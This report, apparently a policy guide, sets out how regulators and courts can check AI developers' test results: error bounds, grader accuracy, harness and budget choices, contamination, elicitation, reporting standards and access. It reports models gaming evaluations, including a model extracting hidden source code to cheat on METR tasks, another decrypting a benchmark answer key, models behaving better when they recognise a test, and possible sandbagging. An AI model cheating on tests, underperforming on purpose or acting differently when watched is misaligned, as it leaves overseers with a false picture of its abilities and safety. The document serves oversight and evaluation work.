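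The corrected figure depends on how accurately the grader's error rates were estimated. Suppose the 2% came from 1,000 answers, and people had checked the grader on 50 harmful and 200 harmless examples. The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which allows for chance in both samples, then runs from zero to about 3.3%. Most of that width comes from the 200 harmless examples, where one more false alarm would have lowered the corrected rate from 1.3% to 0.6%.

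For the developer with no flags, the formula gives an impossible negative rate. A grader with 99% specificity should raise about three false alarms in 300 harmless answers and has only a 5% chance of raising none, so a perfect record is slightly suspicious. The grader may hardly ever flag anything, or staff may have reviewed the flags and removed some. A cautious decision-maker can ignore false alarms and divide the upper bound by the grader's sensitivity. If the grader catches 80% of harmful answers, the bound rises from 1% to 1.2%.

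Sensitivity can be much lower than 80%. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (*What Counts as Attack Success?*, 2026) ran eight automated graders on the same 1,040 answers, which two Llama models gave under an automated attack. The first author labelled 48 of the answers (4.6%) as harmful. The last column below applies the cautious correction to a test in which the grader flagged none of 300 answers, assuming each measured sensitivity is exact.

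| Grader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported harm rate | Bound after 300 unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 of 48 (94%) | 972 of 992 (98.0%) | 6.3% | 1.1% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 of 48 (56%) | 986 of 992 (99.4%) | 3.2% | 1.8% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 13 of 48 (27%) | 947 of 992 (95.5%) | 5.6% | 3.7% |

OpenAI Moderation missed 35 of the 48 harmful answers and wrongly flagged 45 harmless ones. These errors largely offset each other, so its overall rate of harmful answers was fairly close to the rate found by human graders. Anyone who checked only the overall rate would have thought it a decent grader.

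These are one person's labels, and some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. The first author counted steps towards a weapon as harmful even if they wouldn't work, but counted fake news only if it could plausibly do damage. The harm rate also depends on the pass mark. With one grader that scored answers from 1 to 5, counting scores of 3 and above as harmful gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only 5s gave 1.3%.

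Measuring a grader's errors on one model and applying them to another is also risky. The HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 harmful answers from Llama 2 but only 10 of 26 from Llama 3, mostly because it missed misinformation. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that such differences distort the corrected rate, and more so when the formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is small. A denominator of zero means the grader is no better than guessing. In one of Fiedler's tests, the denominator for an AI grader marking biology answers was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In such cases, Fiedler advises treating every estimate with more caution instead of looking for a cleverer formula.

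AI graders' accuracy also depends on the subject. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that AI graders were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Accuracy can also fall when adversarial prompts are used to draw out the answers. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that several common graders did little better than chance on such answers.

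A developer may well publish a single error rate for its grader, which can mislead even when the grader is good. *SARSteer* (2025), a paper on safeguards for audio models, compared its grader with human labels on 500 answers and gave the rate of missed harm as 3 in 500. But people had judged only 186 of the answers unsafe, so the grader missed 3 in 186, or 1.6%, which is still low. Readers can catch the mistake because the paper prints the full table of agreements and disagreements, which also shows that the grader wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe answers.

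The effects of clustering and grader error combine. With 30 templates, a ρ of 0.5 and a grader that catches 80% of harmful answers, the 3.4% bound becomes about 4.2%. The developer's 300 clean answers would be compatible with one harmful answer in 24.

### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Developers also report comparisons, for instance between people who had a model's help and people who didn't. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so a company that finds no statistically significant difference in one has not shown that the model had no effect.

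*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models without active safety classifiers. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

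Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The P value was 0.759, so the trial found no significant benefit. But the risk ratio, the success rate with AI divided by the rate without, was 0.79 with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

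The trial was too small because the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Other results in the trial suggest some benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That estimate doesn't prove a benefit either, because the interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, and because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

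Hong and colleagues conclude that the AI models of mid-2025 did not substantially increase novices' completion of complex laboratory work, and that the average benefit per task is probably modest. That summary is reasonable, but a regulator might not consider a 2.6-fold increase modest if many people were trying. If the regulator had decided beforehand that a doubling was unacceptable, the trial would not have shown that the models were acceptable, because both intervals include 2. To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the whole interval has to lie below the smallest effect that would matter.

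### The figures to require

Official guidance on these points is new and voluntary. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* sought comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft, AI 800-2, which includes practices for analysing and reporting results. In July 2026, government AI institutes published the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice*. It tells evaluators to calculate how many test items they need, run each item several times, check AI graders against human judgement and report the uncertainty. It excludes refusal tests like the one in the example and doesn't cover how to interpret the results.

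A regulator or court therefore has to work out for itself what to ask for. It also has to supply one figure that no test can provide, the highest failure rate it would accept, preferably before it sees the results. From the developer, it should require:

- **The number of failures and the number of trials, for each kind of harm.** If the 300 requests cover ten kinds of harm equally, each has only 30 trials and a bound of 9.5%. Kaur looked at nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that gave both numbers exactly for a harm rate.
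- **What the developer counted as a trial.** This includes the number of templates, the variants of each, the attempts per request, and the assumed correlation with the reason for choosing it.
- **The 95% upper bound on the failure rate,** before and after adjusting for related requests.
- **The chance of at least one harmful answer in a stated number of attempts,** such as 1,000, at the upper bound as well as at the best estimate.
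- **The full table comparing the grader with human labels.** The labelled answers should come from the model under test and cover each kind of harm, and the developer should state its definition of harm and its pass mark.
- **The corrected failure rate, with an interval** that allows for chance in both the test and the check on the grader.
- **For any claim of "no difference", the estimated effect and its interval.** The developer should also give the smallest effect it considered important and the study's chance of detecting it, and show that it fixed both before the study began.

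## How test conditions change the result

A developer's choices about how to run a test can change the same model's score much more than chance or the grader's mistakes can. A confidence interval for the 300 requests accounts for chance and, with a correction, for the grader's mistakes, but not for these choices. Most of the choices are defensible, but the score can be misleading if a decision-maker doesn't know which ones the developer made, or if the test conditions differ from those in which people will use the model.

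### The harness

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark run by ARC Prize, is a set of simple computer games without instructions. The player has to work out the rules and the goal by trial and error. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize had used two different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test.

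The two harnesses differ mainly in how they handle memory. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models to keep their hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long conversations. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models fairly, and the Provider Adapter harness to measure how well a model performs with its maker's own features.

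Each of the two headline scores is also the best of six runs at different levels of reasoning effort. In the Standard harness, the other five runs scored between 17.5% and 59.3%. With the adapter, all six scored at least 96.7%. A developer that published only its best score would hide how much the result depended on reasoning effort.

OpenAI had made a similar discovery in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI switched on two settings it uses in its own products, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The company recommends testing models with those settings because they best match real use.

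That recommendation benefits OpenAI, but it seems right and applies equally to tests of dangerous abilities. If a generic harness can cut a score to a third, a model's failure to hack a computer with one is weak evidence that it can't. A regulator should ask whether the developer ran those tests with a harness at least as good as the one customers get.

### Attempts and budget

FrontierMath Erdős is a set of 68 mathematical conjectures, all unsolved in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in a form that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes an official run in which five models each got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and varied setups, and it solved five in all. The official run cost roughly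 $20,000, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000.

Some solutions needed more money and some needed more attempts. Astra proved one conjecture in one of three attempts, at a cost of $617, so a single attempt could easily have missed it even without the $300 limit. But extra spending didn't always help. Epoch made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none.

The benchmark paper *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) reports that all 66 of Astra's failed attempts in the official run ended at the spending limit. Reaching that limit does not show that a model lacks the ability. Giving up or submitting a wrong answer with money left would be stronger evidence, so an outsider should ask how each failed attempt ended.

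The paper also discloses a mistake that nobody could have found from the score. OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch metered the spending at an older model's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Attempts that should have stopped at $300 ran to between $545 and $572. Astra had disproved a third conjecture, but Epoch removed it from the score because it cost $405, which was over the limit. Epoch couldn't correct for how the error might have affected Astra's work. Astra's budget tool still showed about $140 remaining when it had spent $300, and it might have worked differently with the right figure.

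By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) page listed 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by somebody, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs. Astra's score under Epoch's rules is still 3%, but these solutions suggest that a low score on a fixed budget can quickly become a poor guide to what AI can do.

In a test for misuse, the budget should match what an attacker could spend. A limit of $300 might be realistic for an amateur, but not for a criminal group or a government. The developer should report the score at several budgets, along with the number of attempts. The length of each run also matters. OpenAI paused internal use of a long-running model after a series of incidents in 2026, and concluded that a test should reflect the tasks and run lengths of real deployment.

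### The scoring rule

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, summarises a model's ability as a "50% time horizon", the task length at which the model would succeed half the time. Task length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs, according to eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026). A model with a two-hour horizon would complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. To estimate the horizon, METR uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. It then fits a curve to the results, showing how the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which that rate is 50%.

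When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods that the task forbids. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimated horizon depended mostly on how METR counted these attempts:

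| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Outside the range that METR considers reliable |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts left it with no data for several of the informative long tasks and made the interval extremely wide. Based on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend, METR still concluded that the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of other leading models.

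How to score cheating depends on the claim being tested. If a company says that its model can do a job as instructed, cheating should count as failure. If it says that the model *cannot* do the job, counting cheating as failure could be misleading, because the model might have done the task honestly had it not found a shortcut. A plaintiff who alleges that the model breaks rules may care more about the cheating than about the model's time horizon.

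A developer should report the score under each plausible rule, the number of attempts affected, and when it chose its rule. It should also provide the exact instructions it gave the model, since METR believes their wording can influence how often a model cheats.

### Tools, safeguards and versions

Tools can make a test too easy. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* describes a test of how well Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could find obscure information online. The model identified the benchmark, found the encrypted answer key and decrypted it. But a test of a dangerous ability can be too hard if the model lacks tools that real users would have. Testers should give the model the tools a realistic user would have, block access to the answers, and log what the model does with each tool.

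A test of one model may also cover only part of a product. When the filters in Claude Fable 5.2 block a request, Opus 4.8 answers it if it concerns cybersecurity and Opus 5 answers it if it concerns biology, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A customer could therefore receive a harmful answer from a model that the Fable 5.2 tests did not cover.

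The filters change between releases. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1. Anthropic says the new safeguards are just as robust, and they may be, but a test of the old filters can't confirm it.

The model may also change between the test and the release. According to the Mythos 5.2 system card, as quoted by Zvi, METR tested an early version that was stronger at AI research than the released one. A capability evaluation of a stronger version is conservative, because it would tend to overstate the released model's ability. A safeguard evaluation of that version is not necessarily conservative, because later training can make a model both less capable and less likely to refuse. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR had both the final version and a "railfree" one.

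Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks as a company adjusts its model or the surrounding software. They want every audit finding to come with the conditions it depends on, and to lapse when those conditions change. The same should apply to developers' own results, so an outsider should ask for the exact version and settings tested and a list of everything the company has changed since.

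### Answers in the training data

FrontierMath Erdős uses problems that nobody had solved to avoid contamination, the leak of answers into training data that affected SWE-bench Verified. This protection is temporary, because newer models may be trained on solutions found since. At the end of October, the latest published training cutoff among the models Epoch had tested on the benchmark was June 2026, before any of the solutions existed. For newer models, Epoch suggests excluding every problem solved before the model's cutoff and comparing all models on the rest.

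An outsider can start with the same check, which requires only the model's training cutoff and the date the test became public. Experts may still disagree about what counts as memory. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a spectrum, from reproducing a published solution to combining known techniques in a way that could be legitimate research.

Contamination tends to make a model look more capable, and so more dangerous, in a capability evaluation, but it can make a model look safer in a safeguard evaluation. If the developer trained its model to refuse the 300 requests, or close variants of them, the model may have learned to refuse those in particular. The developer should search its training data for the requests and report what it found.

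### Weak elicitation

If testers make little effort to draw out a dangerous ability, the model will probably score low, which makes the claim that it is safe look better supported than it is. This can happen without anyone falsifying results, for example if the testers use one simple prompt, skip further training of the model and stop after the first failure.

Testers may have advantages over attackers, such as being able to train the model specifically for the dangerous task. Barnett and Thiergart point out that an attacker who steals the model gets the same advantages, so a safety claim that assumes attackers lack them depends on the company's security.

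Further training is also limited because testers need examples to train the model on, so they can't use it to bring out a kind of attack that no human has discovered. Barnett and Thiergart worry most about a model that pursues its own goals, because it might use abilities that testers had failed to draw out.

A court can look at how hard testers tried to bring out a model's abilities, even though it can't measure what they missed. The relevant records show staff hours, computing costs, the prompts and tools used, and any extra training they gave the model for the test. They may also show how the score changed as testers put in more effort. If the score was still rising when they stopped, they had probably not come close to the limit of the model's ability.

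### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A language model can develop this ability without anyone intending it, unlike the Volkswagen cars that the company programmed to detect emissions tests. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its behaviour in the test is a poor guide to its behaviour in use.

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, worked with OpenAI to train the model o3 against covert misbehaviour such as lying and sabotage. The rate of misbehaviour in their tests fell from 13.0% to 0.4%. They also found that the model misbehaved less when it believed it was in a test, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a follow-up from the two organisations, cites o3 as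 a model whose awareness of being tested has already influenced its results.

Anthropic had the same problem that year with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that the model generally behaved unusually well after recognising a test. When researchers suppressed the internal signals linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved more in some cases. It still behaved at least as well as its predecessors, so awareness of being tested explained only part of its good results.

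Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse. OpenAI researchers published a study in November 2026 that compared six models' results in a test called "Respecting Warnings" with their behaviour in similar real programming work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. References to being tested appeared in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

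The likely explanation is that many models misunderstood the test's purpose. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings, but in only 22.8% when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* adds that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use. The test was therefore useful for comparing models, though it gave the wrong rate of misbehaviour. A plaintiff who relies on a bad test result should expect the developer to raise this point.

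Newer models seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic's reviewers read Mythos 5.2's internal states during behavioural tests and found that awareness of being tested influenced a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) takes these numbers from the system card and objects that the card says little about whether awareness made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much. A regulator would most need to know the direction and size of that effect.

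In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026), an outside blogger, gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task measured their behaviour. The line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. The work covered one environment and took a few days, and the author calls the results very tentative.

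Other research has found smaller effects. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models' stated awareness of being tested had only a limited effect on their behaviour. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator that refused to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

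Because the evidence is mixed, a court can't apply a standard discount for test awareness. The developer should measure the effect for the model and test in question. In the example, suppose the model's reasoning mentions a possible test in 240 of the 300 answers. If only the other 60 are evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary use, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5%. Even 5% may be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the 60 requests that seemed natural may also have been milder.

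A developer can also compare test behaviour with anonymised records of real use, as OpenAI did, or measure how recognisable its tests are. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) offers software for measuring this. The test records should also show any restarts, because some automated testers rewind a conversation and try again, for instance after the model's output mentions a suspected test. The developer must then explain whether its harm rate counts harm in only the final version of each conversation, counts harm in any version, or averages across all versions.

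Awareness of being tested could distort capability evaluations too. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report accepts that a model could deliberately underperform in tests of dangerous abilities, either on its own initiative or because a person told it to. Testers might then wrongly conclude that the model lacks those abilities.

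### Two opposite incentives

A developer has a commercial reason to want high scores in the tests it advertises. Many press reports compared GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that the two scores came from different harnesses, and acknowledges that TNW's own coverage had made the same mistake. Adamczewski and Bloom see a related bias in announcements about AI and mathematics, where companies publish the solutions but not the number of failed attempts.

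Companies usually have an incentive to score low on tests of dangerous abilities, because a high score can oblige them to add safeguards, restrict access or delay a release. They don't always give in to that incentive. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi credits OpenAI with openly declaring that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

A high score on a cybersecurity test can attract customers as well as indicate danger. Anthropic promotes Mythos 5.2 as its best model for security work, and says that it rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 known software flaws. A developer that can sell an ability has less reason to hide it. Developers cannot openly sell help with biological weapons, so they are probably more tempted to run weak tests for that ability.

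A useful check is to compare how the same company ran the two kinds of test. If it spent weeks tuning prompts for a coding benchmark and an afternoon on a weapons test, the difference should show in the files:

| Condition | Signs of a push for a high score | Signs of a push for a low danger score |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Custom harness for its own model, generic one for rivals | Generic harness, though the product has a better one |
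| Attempts and budget | Best of many runs, with no count of failures | One attempt each, with many stopped at the limit |
| Scoring rule | Rule chosen after the results, or shortcuts counted as successes | Partial successes and shortcuts counted as failures |
| Tools | Web access, with no check for leaked answers | No access to tools that real users have |
| Safeguards and version | An experimental version that nobody can buy | Refusals counted as inability, or a weaker version than the one released |
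| Training data | A public test older than the training cutoff | Refusal requests that also appear in the training data |
| Elicitation | Repeated tuning on the test itself | Few staff hours, and a score still rising at the end |
| Evaluation awareness | No comparison with performance in real use | Suspicious transcripts mixed in with the rest, or restarts missing |

Any of these signs can have an innocent explanation, such as a deadline or a shortage of computing power. The developer should have a chance to explain and to rerun the test under the missing condition.

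## The records and model access needed for a check

A published score rarely shows whether the developer ran a weak or flattering test. The evidence is usually in the company's files. Those files show only what the company did, so an outsider needs access to the model to learn what a better test would have found.

### The records

For the 300 requests, an outsider would need the following:

| Record | What an outsider can check with it |
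|---|---|
| Exact model identifier, with filters and settings | Whether customers get what the company tested |
| All the tasks, or a sealed sample of them | Which harms the requests cover, and how many are variants of one template |
| Full prompts, including standing instructions | Whether the wording gave away that this was a test |
| Harness code | Which tools, memory and limits the model had |
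| Every run, including discarded ones | Whether the company reported only its best result |
| Transcripts | Whether the model refused, failed or cheated, and whether the grader was right |
| The grader's instructions and marks | What counted as harmful |
| Thresholds, with proof of their date | Whether the company moved the pass mark after seeing the results |
| A log of deviations from the plan | Whether a change during the test, such as a wrong budget limit, affected the score |

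Discarded runs matter because a developer can get a clean result by repeating the test. A model that gives a harmful answer to 1% of requests will rarely pass a single 300-request test, but if the developer runs the test ten times, with fresh requests each time, the chance of at least one clean run is about 40%. A report of only that run would look the same as an honest report of a single test. A crashed server can be a good reason to discard a run, but the developer should still keep the run and write down the reason. An outsider can look for missing runs by comparing the list of runs with a record kept for another purpose, such as the computing bill or the server's count of requests.

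To prove that it set the pass mark in advance, a developer can deposit its plan with a regulator or another third party, or publish a cryptographic hash of the plan, which is a short code computed from the file. The hash doesn't reveal the plan, but it will no longer match the file if anyone changes a word.

Some tasks have to stay secret because future models might train on them or because the questions are dangerous. The developer can then give the outside reviewer a sample to read but not share. The reviewer should choose the sample, since a developer could leave out flawed tasks.

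The name of a benchmark doesn't identify the tasks precisely enough for a check. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a GPT-5 score of 0.994 on "MATH". The score is the accuracy on the advanced part of MATH-500, one of several benchmarks in the MATH family.

### The STREAM standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a checklist for reporting tests of whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The checklist has 28 items, though some apply only to certain kinds of test. A report earns half a point for meeting an item's minimum and a full point for meeting all of it. The items fall into six groups:

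- *Threat relevance (3 items).* The report names the ability that the test measures, who might misuse it and how. It says whether a score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks that ability. It also prints an example question with an answer.
- *Construction and grading (9 items).* The report gives the number of questions, the answer format and scoring, and who wrote the answer key. If people graded the answers, it covers their qualifications, their instructions and how far they agreed. If a model did, it names the model, describes its instructions and says whether anyone checked it against human graders.
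- *Elicitation (3 items).* The report identifies the version tested and says whether it matches the released one. It lists the safeguards that were on and any attempts to get round them. It also describes the prompts, tools, harness, sampling and any further training.
- *Performance (3 items).* The report gives suitable statistics, such as the average or best score, then the uncertainty and the number of runs. It also gives results under other conditions, or says that the developer tried none.
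- *Baseline (5 items).* If people took the same test, the report says who they were, how they scored, and what time and resources they had. If nobody did, it explains why and offers another comparison.
- *Interpretation (5 items).* The report connects its conclusion to the evidence and says what results would have overturned it. It predicts how performance may improve in the next few months. It also says how long staff had to consider the results before release, and whether they had notable doubts or disagreements.

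To get full credit, a developer must give the details a critic would need. For elicitation, a list of methods meets the minimum, but full credit requires the process for designing prompts, the data used in any fine-tuning (further training) and the limits on computing. For threat relevance, full credit requires actual score ranges and a statement of whether the developer set them before the test. In one of the standard's invented examples, a developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the novices' score, would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level laboratory skills. A higher score would be only minor evidence that it has them, and would call for more testing.

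STREAM is a standard for reports on tests, not for the tests themselves. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet it even if the tests are highly flawed, as long as the report gives readers enough information to find the flaws. The standard also mostly calls for descriptions, so a developer could describe its grader accurately and still miss errors that only the transcripts would show.

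The first version covers benchmarks, but not trials with human participants or red teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave. The 300-request test evaluates safeguards, so it isn't covered either, but most of the items would still apply to it. The developer's one-sentence claim would get credit for the number of requests, the result and perhaps the conclusion, but not for elicitation, grading or uncertainty.

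### The European model report

The model report under the European Code goes to a regulator, so it can include material that would be unsafe to publish. Besides the random samples and the justification of risk described earlier, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires:

- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's full ability drawn out
- a comparison of scores across model versions and test settings, and with human results where they exist
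- any individual run that materially affects the understanding of a risk
- the limitations of each safeguard
- the access and resources that the company gave its own testers and outside evaluators (the outsiders may send their part directly to the AI Office)
- a high-level account of how the company plans to develop the model over the next six months

The report must also include a specification of how the company intends the model to operate, according to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*. A regulator can compare this specification with the results of a propensity evaluation.

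A company must update the report if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Examples include new tools, further training, a serious incident or a better test method. If a deliberate change to the model requires an update, the company must finish the update before releasing the changed version. It must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. Each update must include a log of what changed and why. These rules should help reduce the risk that a reported result describes an outdated version of the model.

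The minimum of five random samples per evaluation is less useful. Suppose the grader wrongly passed three harmful answers among the 300. Five answers picked at random would have about a 5% chance of including at least one of them, and even 150 would miss all three about one time in eight. For a test this small, the AI Office should ask for all 300 answers. The requirements for test results call for descriptions of the method but not the harness code, so the AI Office may have to request the code separately.

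### What published reports leave out

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reports were among the most detailed at the time, and the researchers scored each item on the best example from any of the three. Even so, only eight of 23 items earned full credit, while eight earned half and seven none. No report gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or concrete conditions that would have overturned its conclusion.

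Individual tests scored lower than this composite. The best-documented test in the Gemini report earned at least partial credit on only 5 of 19 applicable items, and the best-documented test in the Opus 4 report did so on 11 of 23.

Some of the omissions changed what a reader would conclude. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. One of these comparisons favors Gemini because the experts took a harder version of the test.

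OpenAI reported the same score, 59%, for o3 and its predecessor o1 on a virology troubleshooting test. It used a version in which the model picks one correct answer from a list. In the version recommended by SecureBio, which made the test, the model has to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. OpenAI did name the format it used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only afterwards, so it seems more likely that nobody had explained why the format mattered than that OpenAI was hiding something.

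All three researchers also helped write STREAM. It came out after the reports, so the companies could not have followed it. The researchers did send their marks to the companies for comment. Newer reports may be better.

Public test results in general are documented less fully. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. They found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the prompt template, the maximum length of an answer or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the outside reports included 16.6% of these settings and the developers' reports included none.

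Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had a result from only one party, so readers usually had nothing to compare it with. When several organisations reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half the cases.

Some of the settings may be missing only from the community database that supplied the results, not from the original reports. A developer needed these settings to run its test, so it should usually be able to produce them when asked. Being unable to produce them is a more serious problem than leaving them out of a report.

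### What each level of access allows

Records can't show how the model would have answered a different question. How much an outsider can find out about that depends on the access:

| Access | What an outsider can check | What stays uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only, as a customer has | How the product answers new requests, and whether rephrasing defeats it | Whether a refusal hides an ability, and whether the company has changed the model since its test |
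| Safeguards removed | What the underlying model can do, and how much the safeguards add | Abilities that prompting alone does not bring out |
| Permission to fine-tune | Whether further training brings out an ability or undoes the refusals | What happens inside the model, and how complete the company's records are |
| Weights and internal staff | Internal signals during a test, the match between tested and released versions, and the reasons for dropping a run | Whether better testers would have found more |

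Query access is enough to challenge some claims. If an expert sends the released model 300 new requests of the kind the developer tested and gets ten harmful answers, the developer's clean result is no longer strong evidence that the product is safe. But query access usually can't support the claim that a model *lacks* an ability. In its 2025 evaluation of o3, METR warned that its set-up was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", meaning deliberate underperformance. *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (Uuk, 2026) cites this evaluation and argues that METR would have needed the model's internal reasoning to detect sandbagging. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation.

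Testing a model without its safeguards shows what an attacker might get after defeating them. This test can understate what the model can do, because the extra training that removes refusals can also make a model less capable. McCaslin and colleagues mention an OpenAI model that scored higher on two chemistry and biology tests with its safeguards than without them. An outsider should therefore test both versions and use the higher score when judging the model's capability.

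Permission to fine-tune matters most when the developer says it has removed dangerous knowledge from the model using a method called unlearning. An attacker may be able to recover that knowledge. An outsider can try to recover it too, by training the model on related material and repeating the test.

The weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how a model responds. Researchers who have the weights can observe and alter the model's internal signals, as Anthropic's researchers did when they suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests. Staff can explain things that aren't in the files, such as why they chose one set of transcripts over another.

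The level of access should match the claim. Query access and the test records may be enough to check a claim about what customers receive. To check a claim that the model can't help build a weapon, an outside assessor needs a version without safeguards and, preferably, the ability to fine-tune it. To check a claim that the model behaves well when nobody is watching, the assessor will want access to at least its hidden reasoning.

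### Time, computing and monitoring

Even full access is of little use to an evaluator with two days and a low query limit. At 1,000 requests a day, it would take a month to run the nearly 30,000 trials without a failure needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Tests of agents cost much more per attempt. Uuk reports that outside evaluators widely believe the thoroughness of an evaluation depends closely on how long they have access. More time also lets them design tests that the model is less likely to recognise as tests.

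Evaluators may also need to work without the provider monitoring them. A company that can see an evaluator's questions could train its next model to answer them well, or adapt the current model's behaviour during the evaluation. But companies have a legitimate reason to keep logs, because they use them to detect theft and misuse. As a compromise, an independent party could hold the logs and open them only if there is evidence of a security breach.

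### The European Commission's power to demand access

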